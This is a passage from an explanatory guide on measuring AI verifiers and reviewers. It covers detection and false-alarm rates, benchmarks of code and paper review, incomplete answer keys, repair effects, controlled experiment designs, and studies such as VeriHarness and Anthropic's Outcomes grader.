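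A higher detection rate would hardly help in the last case. Even if the verifier caught all 10 defective drafts, its precision would rise only to 9%. It would have to lower its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% to get back to 47%. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, Sauron has a precision of 98% when half of the work is faulty, but only 33% when 1% is.

These calculations assume that the verifier's rates stay the same. That may be optimistic if defects are rare because the producer has improved, since the remaining defects are probably harder to find.

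### Two verifiers that accepted everything

A test also needs defective work, or a verifier that accepts everything will look perfect. An experiment in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) shows how easily a test without defective work could mislead a developer.

In their system, AI agents change the settings of a computer network. Software then collects a dossier of output from the network's routers, and a verifier decides whether the dossier shows that the change worked. The researchers took six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one visible defect:

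- a snapshot that was out of date
- output attributed to a command that was not part of the plan
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

The system's automatic checks had no rules for these four defects, so only the verifier could catch them. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted all 6 clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. If the test had included only clean dossiers, both models would have had perfect scores. Repeating the check caught no defects, and requiring the two models to agree would not have caught any either.

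Before the test, the researchers had also written a small program with fixed rules for the four kinds of defect. It accepted the 6 clean dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones. If a developer can define a kind of defect precisely, it makes sense to check for it with code. But the program's perfect score doesn't measure how well it detects other defects, because the researchers wrote its rules for the ones they planned to add. It would probably accept a dossier with a fifth kind of defect.

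The experiment also does not show how a stronger model would have done, because both verifiers were small, fast models. All the altered dossiers came from just six originals.

### Stronger models compared with experts

Chen and colleagues tested two much stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 50 of the finance tasks that experts had reviewed. Like the experts, the models received each question, its answer key, the scoring rules and the source documents. They could also reopen the original sources and redo calculations.

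| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged | 14 | 12 |
| Problems found, of the 5 that the experts found | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9 | 7 |
| Precision | 36% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 16% |

In most of the false alarms (six from Fable and four from Astra), the model called the scoring unfair when the scoring only used equivalent wording or required ordinary precision or formatting. Fable overlooked a limit the question had set on its scope three times, and Astra did so twice. Astra also objected once to lenient scoring.

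So the models mostly applied the wrong standard rather than misreading the sources. The Veritas auditor made similar mistakes when it reported intended behavior as a defect. Sanayei and colleagues also examined all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human labels on 2,586 requirements. In 48 of them, Sauron read the requirement more strictly than the people did, and in all but three the dispute was about what the requirement meant. A developer may be able to prevent many such false alarms by writing a clearer specification.

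Finding all five problems is impressive, but five is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A verifier that catches only 55% of such problems would still find all five about 5% of the time. The experts may also have missed some problems, so some of the "false" alarms may be correct.

The false-alarm rate varied by field too. The models flagged only 1 to 4 of 50 tasks each in law, energy and medicine. Chen and colleagues recommend using the models as a first screen, with an expert checking what they flag. On these finance tasks, an expert using Fable this way would have read 14 tasks instead of 50 and missed none of the known problems.

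### A benchmark of code review

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, CRBugBench, for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* It has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Each contains a bug that people later fixed. In half of the open-source cases, a human reviewer noticed the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, someone reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines.

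The reviewing agent receives the project as it stood at the time, without any later history. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, starting with the most serious, and three models from different companies compare the findings with the known bug. If at least two models match the bug to one of the first five findings, the agent gets credit. The limit of five stops an agent from succeeding by listing every possible problem. The researchers also scored 40 samples by hand, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly with the panel's.

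The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and that were found later. A benchmark made only from reviewers' comments would therefore overestimate how well an agent catches the bugs that people miss. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% of the bugs five months earlier, so such results go out of date quickly.

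Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Some of the public code may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code can't have been.

Yang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments, another case of a verifier accepting the producer's framing. The benchmark measures only detection, because every pull request contains a known bug and nobody checks whether an agent's other findings are real.

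### A benchmark of errors in research papers

Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark also measures false alarms. Reviewers receive four copies of each paper, one unaltered and three with a few seeded errors, for a total of 357 errors. A panel of three models decides whether a review identified each error. The researchers compared the panel's decisions with a person's for only one paper.

| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics | Errors found in machine learning |
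|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 61% | 73% |
| Claude Code with a one-sentence request | 29% | 34% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1% | 2% |

The two Claude Code reviewers had the same model and tools. The agent read the astrophysics papers and replied when given the short request, but wrote and ran programs to check the calculations when given the detailed instructions. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, and a developer should measure it again after changing any of them.

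Detection rates also varied widely by kind of error, which the totals don't show. Skepthical found 82% of the general errors in astrophysics but only 47% of the citation errors, even though it looks up the cited papers. No other system found more than 27% of those citation errors, including Claude Code, which could have looked up the papers but never did.

The unaltered papers may also contain real errors, so the researchers could not assume that every flag a reviewer raised on them was false. They checked the flags using models, calculations and the cited papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Mathematical flags were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

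The researchers use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are clearly false. This is closer to one minus precision than to the false-alarm rate, and the difference can be large. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers. Only 2.8% of the flags were clearly false, but an author would still have had about seven to consider per paper, on average.

### Deciding whether a report matches a defect

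A verifier's measured detection rate also depends on what counts as finding a defect. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each at three levels of effort, on 55 bug fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. The models rejected a wrong fix in 205 of 495 reviews, or 41%. But only 146 of those reviews named the defect that made the fix fail a stricter set of tests. Another 23 named it in part, and 36 named something else. If only the 146 reviews that fully named the defect count, the detection rate falls to 29%.

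Some reviews did the reverse, describing the defect but accepting the fix. A test that checks only the verdicts would miss this too. Language models classified the reviews after the main results were known, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern.

### True defects missing from the answer key

A scorer usually compares each report with a list of known defects and counts it as a false alarm if it matches none. This works only if the list is complete. Suppose a program has ten defects but the list includes only four. A verifier that finds all ten gets a precision of 40%, the same as one that finds those four and reports six that don't exist.

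In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem can be. They took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents then searched the original versions for bugs. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched the list, which would normally suggest that nearly all the findings were wrong.

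The researchers then had other agents test a sample of the findings by running the code. These agents confirmed 84% of the sampled findings that were not on the list. A person graded 180 of the findings and agreed with the agents in 93% of the cases where both reached a conclusion. Out of 100 typical findings, about 85 are real bugs, including about 7 that match the list.

Maintainers had not yet fixed every bug, and they may never fix some. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a verifier that found exactly the bugs people would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26–47% against the list. The agents found less than 21% of the listed bugs. Most of what they reported was real, but they tended to report local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed cases where a program failed to handle a supported kind of input.

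Researchers can make the list more complete by adding real defects that models find. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues from human review comments on 200 pull requests. The researchers then generated more comments with six models and had 80 software engineers check them, which raised the total to 1,505. A verifier that reported only the 1,114 additional issues would have had a precision of zero under the original list. Yang and colleagues point out that this method cannot add bugs that all the models miss.

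Another option is to give unmatched reports their own category. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts comments into those that match a human reviewer's concern, those that are plausible but unmatched, and those that are fabricated, such as a comment describing a bug that does not exist. Only the fabricated comments are clearly false alarms.

Seeding defects does not avoid the problem, because the original work may already contain defects. In Song's comparison of reviewers, the scoring program checked findings only against the planted errors, so if a reviewer found a mistake that Claude had made while writing the original work, the program counted it as a false alarm.

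### Mistakes in the labels

Some of the defects on the list may not be defects. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 errors it had automatically added to papers and judged 33 valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. Lists of real bugs have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that 37 of 40 sampled bugs in CRBugBench were valid and possible for a reviewer to detect.

In PROBE, a person rejected 12 of 100 sampled bug labels. If 12% of all the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would appear to find only 88% of the bugs. An AI agent audited the same sample and rejected 17 labels, but only 6 labels were rejected by both. PROBE kept the whole list because neither set of rejections was clearly right. It is safer to have at least two people check a sample of the labels, and to report both how often they agree and how many labels they reject.

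Agreement on labels can be low even among experienced people. For *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers classified 60 AI review comments as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion, or being noise. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. A difference of a few percentage points between two verifiers' scores may therefore come from the labels.

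### What accepted comments can measure

Companies often report the share of a reviewer's comments that developers accept. This rate is easy to collect during normal work and roughly measures precision, although developers may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a correct one. It cannot measure misses, because a missed defect produces no comment. If a verifier makes one correct comment about a program with 20 defects and the developer accepts it, the acceptance rate is 100% but the detection rate is 5%. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of their reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

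Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial code reviewer, on 174 pull requests with one known defect each. AI judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems in the test, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Some of Gemini's useful comments may have concerned other real defects, since the answer key listed only one per pull request. Even so, a team that measured only usefulness would have had no reason to suspect that Gemini missed so many known defects.

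The difference can be just as large in mathematics. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model that checked answers to Olympiad-level problems. The model was nearly always right when it flagged an answer as wrong, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers.

To estimate misses during normal use, someone has to examine work that the verifier passed. In the earlier example, 20 of the 830 passed drafts are defective, so a careful person who checks a random 100 of them will find two or three defective ones on average. That gives only a rough estimate, and the person would have to read far more drafts if defects were rarer.

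## Measuring whether verification improves the finished work

A verifier can find most of the defects in a producer's work without improving the finished work much. The producer may fail to repair the defects, or may respond to a false alarm by breaking something that worked. To find out whether checking is worthwhile, a developer has to compare the drafts with the revised work.

### The net effect of checking and repair

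Five quantities determine what one round of checking and repair does to a large number of drafts:

- *e* is the share of drafts that are defective.
- *d* is the verifier's detection rate.
- *r* is the chance that the producer makes a defective draft sound once the verifier has flagged it.
- *f* is the verifier's false-alarm rate.
- *b* is the chance that a needless repair breaks sound work.

The share of finished work that is defective is then

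*e*(1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

Finished work can be defective because the verifier missed a defect in the draft or the producer failed to repair it. It can also be defective because the verifier wrongly flagged a sound draft and the producer then broke it.

The table applies the formula to a verifier with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The producer repairs half of the defective drafts it gets back and breaks a tenth of the sound ones.

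| Defective drafts in 1,000 | Repaired | Sound drafts broken | Defective after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 105 | 7 | 202 |
| 100 | 35 | 9 | 74 |
| 20 | 7 | 10 | 23 |

Checking cuts the defective share from 30% to 20.2%, but raises it from 2% to 2.3%. It improves the work only if the producer repairs more drafts than it breaks:

*e* × *d* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

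*e* > (*f* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *r* + *f* × *b*)

In the example this is 0.01 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8%. A useful verifier can therefore become harmful when the producer improves, even if the verifier itself doesn't change. The developer can then lower *f*, for example by requiring a witness before any repair, or lower *b*, for example by rerunning all the tests after each repair.

When many drafts are defective, repair deserves as much attention as detection. If 30% of drafts are defective, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% lowers the share of finished work with defects from 20.2% to 17.2%. Raising the repair rate from 50% to 70% instead lowers it to 16.0%. The two rates also depend on each other, since a rejection for the wrong reason counts as a detection but rarely leads to a repair.

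More rounds help up to a point. If all the rates stayed the same, the defective share would fall from 30% to 20.2%, then 13.9%, then 9.9%, and would approach 2.8%, the level at which the producer breaks as many drafts as it repairs. Real pipelines will probably improve more slowly, because the defects that survive the first round tend to be hard to find or repair.

The formula counts pieces of work, so repairing one of three defects in a piece does not improve the score. It also treats all defects as equally serious, although a developer may reasonably accept several new typos in exchange for fixing one error that charges a customer twice.

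### Agents that check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured most of these quantities for ten AI models working as agents that type commands into a terminal. Each agent checked its own work in the same session, so the rates may not hold for a separate verifier.

Each agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. Three language models then read the records, marked where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether its first checks after that point exposed an error. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the first solution was correct before the agent repaired anything.

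In one task, the agent had to complete a computer-checkable proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first version applied a step in the wrong direction, and the proof checker rejected it. The agent replaced the step, ran the checker again and finished with a correct proof.

| | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% |
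| Right solutions that passed the checks | 90.3% |
| Solutions with a reported error that were in fact wrong | 92.7% |
| Solutions passing the checks that were in fact right | 51.5% |
| Correctly exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% |

Accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first solutions to 57.3% at the end, so the agents' later work was valuable. But a solution that had passed the agent's own checks was only about as likely to be right as wrong. One reason is that about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong.

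The agents differed more in repair than in detection. GPT-5.5 exposed an error in 50% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75% of those. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, exposed an error in 70% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 24% of those. Multiplying the two rates shows that GPT-5.5 corrected about 37% of its wrong solutions this way and Qwen3.5-9B about 16%. A ranking by detection rate would have put the smaller model first. (Its errors may also have been easier to notice.)

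Across the ten agents, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. This is partly because a model that is good at a task is usually also good at repairing its mistakes on it, so better repair alone might raise accuracy less than you would expect from the correlation.

The detection rate may understate how much the agents noticed, since it counts only the first round of checks. Multiplying out each agent's rates suggests that errors exposed in this round account for roughly three quarters of the gain in accuracy, and agents probably found the errors behind the rest later. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 human-reviewed records, the three labeling models got every judgment about a record right in 77% to 87% of cases.

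The researchers then trained three small models to check and repair their work better. The small model first wrote a solution, and a stronger model took over to check it and repair any error. The small model learned only from what the stronger model did. To see where the improvement came from, Luo and colleagues split final accuracy into three parts:

final accuracy = accuracy of first solutions + wrong solutions made right − right solutions made wrong

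Training raised final accuracy by 12.7 points on average, but 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions. A researcher who looked only at final accuracy would have attributed the whole improvement to better checking and repair.

### A controlled comparison

A sound experiment has to separate the effect of checking from everything else that can change the result. It should include at least these five arrangements, or arms:

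| Arm | What happens to each draft |
|---|---|
| No check | The producer hands it over unchanged |
| Self-check | The producer reviews and revises it in the same session |
| Detector | A verifier in a fresh context looks for defects, and the producer repairs them |
| Reproducer | A verifier does the task again without seeing the draft, a comparer traces the differences, and the producer makes repairs |
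| More attempts | The budget for checking pays for further drafts, and a fixed rule picks one |

The no-check arm is the baseline. Without it, a developer has only before-and-after figures like the Claude Code team's, which also reflect better models and other changes. The self-check arm shows whether a second agent adds anything beyond the producer checking its own work.

Researchers most often leave out the last arm. A pipeline with a verifier uses more computation than a single attempt, and more computation tends to help however an agent spends it. *ProofCouncil* cost about thirty times as much as the single query it was compared with, but it had no such arm. Anthropic's comparison of its application builder with one agent also lacked one.

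The rule for picking a draft in this arm must be one that a developer could use, such as a majority vote or the number of existing tests passed. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes an arm that selects a successful attempt out of three if there is one. This arm gives an upper limit for selection but isn't a realistic alternative, because it requires knowing which attempts succeeded.

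Another useful comparison is to have the producer revise its draft without a verifier's report. If this improves the work as much as the detector arm does, the benefit comes from the revision, and the reports add little.

**Giving every arm the same drafts removes one source of luck.** If each arm produces its own drafts, one may get better drafts by chance. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two sets of its drafts will differ by seven or more solved tasks about a third of the time, even if nobody checks either set.

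**The grader should be independent of the verifier, such as hidden tests or an expert.** A loop that runs until the verifier approves will end with work the verifier approves, so if the verifier also grades the experiment, its pipeline can get a perfect score even if it never detects double charges. The grader should not be told which arm of the experiment the work came from, because a grader who expects verification to help may judge verified work more leniently. Grading should cover the whole piece of work, since a repair may have broken a part the verifier did not flag.

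Measuring an improvement takes repeated runs, because scores can vary widely from one run to the next. In the terminal study, Qwen3.5-9B solved 23.6%, 27.0% and 29.2% of the tasks in three runs. After training on a stronger model's complete solutions, it solved 32.6%, 27.0% and 23.6%. The training appears to help by 9 points if only the first runs are compared, and to hurt by almost 6 if only the third runs are. Averaged over all three runs, the score rose by about 1 point.

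Repeated runs do not replace a large number of tasks. Three runs on each of 100 tasks give a better estimate for those tasks, but runs on the same task tend to give similar results, so the analysis should not treat the 300 results as independent.

**Comparing each draft with its own revision can detect an improvement that comparing group totals misses.** Suppose 100 of 200 drafts are sound, and checking corrects 20 drafts but breaks 8, which leaves 112 sound ones. An analysis that treats the drafts and revisions as unrelated groups finds a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.23). A paired analysis looks only at the 28 drafts whose status changed, and chance would produce a 20-to-8 split less often (p ≈ 0.04). It also counts the 8 broken drafts, which the net gain of 12 does not show.

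**Evaluations should report the full cost of verification.** The number of model calls is a poor measure of cost because later calls often reread a long conversation. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a design with planning and verification made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls as the simpler one but used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Researchers also have to decide whether to count hardware. *SWE-VERIFIER* assigns no cost to its small verifier because it runs locally, but a developer would still have to pay for the hardware.

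How researchers choose settings can also bias the result. *SWE-VERIFIER* chose how readily each verifier should step in by testing different settings on 202 of the benchmark's 500 tasks with one producer model. It then used a single fixed setting with a second producer model, which is a fairer test. Ideally, researchers choose all settings on tasks left out of the final comparison.

### More attempts for the same budget

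*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of multi-agent systems in which the verifier and one retry use part of the budget that would otherwise go to the producing agent. Verification is then worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than spending that budget on extra generation would. A high detection rate is not enough to show this, because the extra generation might have produced correct work without a verifier.

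*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off by comparing two methods on mathematics and science problems. One method generates many solutions and takes the most common final answer. The other generates fewer solutions, has the model check each one several times, and picks the solution with the highest average score.

Verification looks better if one counts only the solutions. With 32 checks per solution, the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But the checks are expensive. If *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks per solution, and *λ* the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost is proportional to

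*S* × (1 + *λ* × *V*)

The checks in this experiment could be twice as long as the solutions. At that length, four solutions with 32 checks each take as much compute as 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 solutions without checks.

When the researchers counted the computation used for verification, it needed 8 times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better. Verification was more useful when more computation was available, since voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. It also helped more on hard problems. On a set of difficult competition problems, it almost doubled the success rate of voting, but needed 256 times as much computation.

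A model trained to check solutions needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. As the compute budget grew, it was best to increase both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, but to increase solutions faster. According to the formula the researchers fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, a budget ten times as large should be used for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

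These models are now old, and each test set had at most 128 problems. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verification needed only 4 times as much computation as voting to match its results. Voting also requires final answers that a computer can compare, so it doesn't work for most programs and reports.

A second way to use a verifier is to discard the drafts it rejects and start again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the benefit as *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. This measure closely resembles the generation–verification gap.

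To test this measure, the researchers had models write up to ten solutions, stopping when a verifier accepted one. The measure predicted the actual improvement well across 144 pairs of models. Developers can calculate the measure from a single round of checks. The verifier's accuracy predicted the improvement less reliably, because models that were better at solving problems were more accurate verifiers overall but also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models.

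Replacing a rejected draft with a new one can work better than repairing it. When 300 of 1,000 drafts are defective, the earlier verifier accepts 630 sound drafts and 90 defective ones, so 87.5% of the accepted work is sound, up from 70% before verification. With repair, only 79.8% of the finished work was sound. False alarms also do less harm, because they lead to a new draft rather than an unnecessary change to a good one. If only 2% of drafts are defective, starting again lowers the defective share to about 0.7%, while repair raised it to 2.3%.

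This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the producer gets a task wrong every time, starting again only gives the verifier more chances to miss the error. Restarting a long task also wastes a lot of work when only one line is wrong.

The same study suggests that some models gain little from another self-check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 73% and 96% of the solutions from two newer model families, compared with 1–2% for two older families. No model received a verifier's feedback, so the experiments did not include repair.

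Research on selecting among attempts often reports gains without comparing them to a baseline with the same total budget. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), selecting among several attempts raised the success rate from 23.5% for one attempt to 33.0% on a set of software bugs, and from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A simple judge with half the verification budget reached 29.7% and 83.3%, so less than half of each gain came from the new method. The comparison omits a majority vote with the same total budget, which would have shown how much the verifier added on the mathematics problems.

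*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) does match budgets, but it compares two ways of verifying. Its system checks artificial websites on which other agents will train, including whether their tasks can be completed. With one general verifier, 70.4% of the tasks were feasible. A set of coordinated verifiers, each directed to the kinds of defect an earlier repair was likely to affect, raised this to 87.4% with nearly the same number of tokens. How a developer organizes the checks can therefore affect the result even when the budget stays the same.

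### VeriHarness

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison for agents doing long professional tasks. It tests whether a model can verify its own work without help from a stronger model. The producer attempts each task ten times. A verifier running on the same model then examines the attempts, using the source files and tools but no reference answer.

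The system treats agreement and disagreement between attempts differently. The researchers based this on ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a point, the shared answer was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. Choosing the most common answer would therefore have kept many shared errors and discarded many correct answers.

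One of the paper's illustrations asks for a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final one. All three state the amount in dollars. The system handles this in four steps:

1. A *disagreement resolver* checks the history of the two documents and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right.
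2. A *consensus challenger*, working in a separate context, tests what the attempts have in common. It finds that the currency should be euros.
3. An adjudicator in a fresh context reads both records of evidence, chooses the best attempt as a starting point and plans the corrections.
4. The adjudicator revises that attempt and delivers it with a record of the checks and any unresolved points.

The verifier uses the ten attempts at redoing the task to decide where to look, then looks for evidence of defects. It also has a library of written instructions on common defects, such as a growth rate calculated over the wrong years.

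The researchers tested the system on five benchmarks of reports, spreadsheets, code and other office work. They gave all methods the same ten attempts and ran each verifier three times. The table shows the average score out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with files and tools, picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
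| VeriHarness, picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| New version combining all ten, without checking sources | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Verifier with files and tools, picks one and revises it | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness improved on a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Nine extra attempts and a majority vote added less than one point, so the gain did not come from the extra attempts alone. Combining all ten attempts without checking the sources also did worse than VeriHarness, which suggests that the evidence was more useful than the rewriting. The fairest comparison is probably with the verifier that had the same files and tools and could also revise, which VeriHarness beat by 2.7 and 3.0 points. The last row shows that much better attempts were often available, but no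 method picked them reliably.

The cost depends heavily on whether the developer would have made ten attempts anyway. Selecting an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and revision cost about three times as much. The roughly 26,000 attempts in the study cost over $100,000, or about $4 each, so ten attempts cost around $40 per task. A developer who currently makes one attempt would have to spend more than ten times as much to get the 6 points.

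Prices also complicate the comparison, because model providers charge less for repeated text and most of what the verifier reads is the same from one step to the next. At full price, selection would have cost $5.40 and $13.06. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much spending the verification money on more attempts would have helped. Majority voting gained little from the first nine extra attempts, so a few more would probably not have helped much without a better way to choose among them.

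Most of the grading came from outside the pipeline, but one benchmark's grader was less independent than it looks. It was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which was also the producer and verifier in half of the experiment, so the grader might miss the same errors. The spreadsheet benchmark avoids this problem because it recalculates each workbook and compares it with a reference cell by cell. The gains over one attempt on that benchmark were still 4.9 and 4.2 points.

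The researchers suggest four reasons why a model can catch its own errors. The ten attempts reveal alternatives that are absent from a single attempt. The verifier can concentrate on a few claims instead of the whole task. It can look up evidence for a particular claim, whereas the producer had the same files but nothing prompted it to check that claim. Finally, the library of instructions describes defects that the verifier might otherwise not look for.

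Experiments with parts of the system removed give some support to this explanation. With Claude, the full system scored 56.1. The score fell to 54.3 with only the disagreement resolver, 52.6 with only the consensus challenger, 53.8 without the library, and 55.3 when both kinds of check ran in one context.

On the banking, law and consulting tasks, using VeriHarness to pick one of the ten attempts raised the score by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 when they agreed. In the cases that the researchers could match to the graders' criteria, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. It did miss errors that the attempts shared, and in about 70% of those misses it had checked an earlier, correct result when the error was in a later step.

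The researchers also let the model improve the library by studying its own failures. On tasks it had not studied, scores were 6.8 points higher on the professional tasks and 3.7 points higher on the spreadsheets with the improved library than with the one people had written. One new instruction was not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because repeating it gives the same number.

### Anthropic's separate grader

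Osmani attributes a gain of up to 10 points to a separate grader, but the origin of that gain is less certain because Anthropic has credited it to two different things. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, credited it to the whole service, which runs agents for developers and manages their tools and context. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) later credited it to one feature, Outcomes, which adds the grader. It also reported improvements of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations.

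Neither announcement gives the number of tasks, the number of runs, the cost of each arm or who judged the final files. If the grader in the loop also judged the final files, its approval would count as improvement even if the files were no better.

The grader's design is better documented. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain that the developer writes a task description for the producer and a rubric, a list of criteria, for the grader. After each draft, the service starts a new grader with the same model and tools as the producer. The grader receives the rubric and the draft but not the producer's reasoning. It returns a verdict on each criterion, and the producer revises the work until it passes or the loop reaches its limit, three rounds by default.

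In their example, the producer writes a short report on whether public fast chargers for electric cars make money. The first draft gave no figure for the fees charging stations pay for peak electricity use, and cited a news article for one operator's losses. The second draft included the figure but cited a press release the operator had filed with the US securities regulator. The grader rejected this draft too, because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed, after about 13 minutes in all.

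The example also shows how hard it is to tell what causes the improvement. The task description only required the producer to cover the operator's finances. The rule about annual and quarterly reports was in the rubric, and the producer learned of it from the grader's feedback. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the criteria themselves, as in Anthropic's website experiments. Nowicki and Bhat agree that giving the producer the rubric at the start helps, but they argue that the producer would still not check its own quotations. An experiment could test what verification adds beyond the criteria by giving the producer the full rubric in every arm.

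They also warn that a grader will approve everything by default if the rubric is vague. For example, a grader checking whether the report covers electricity fees can pass the report after finding any paragraph on the subject. The grader has to find a specific figure if the rubric requires one, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs.
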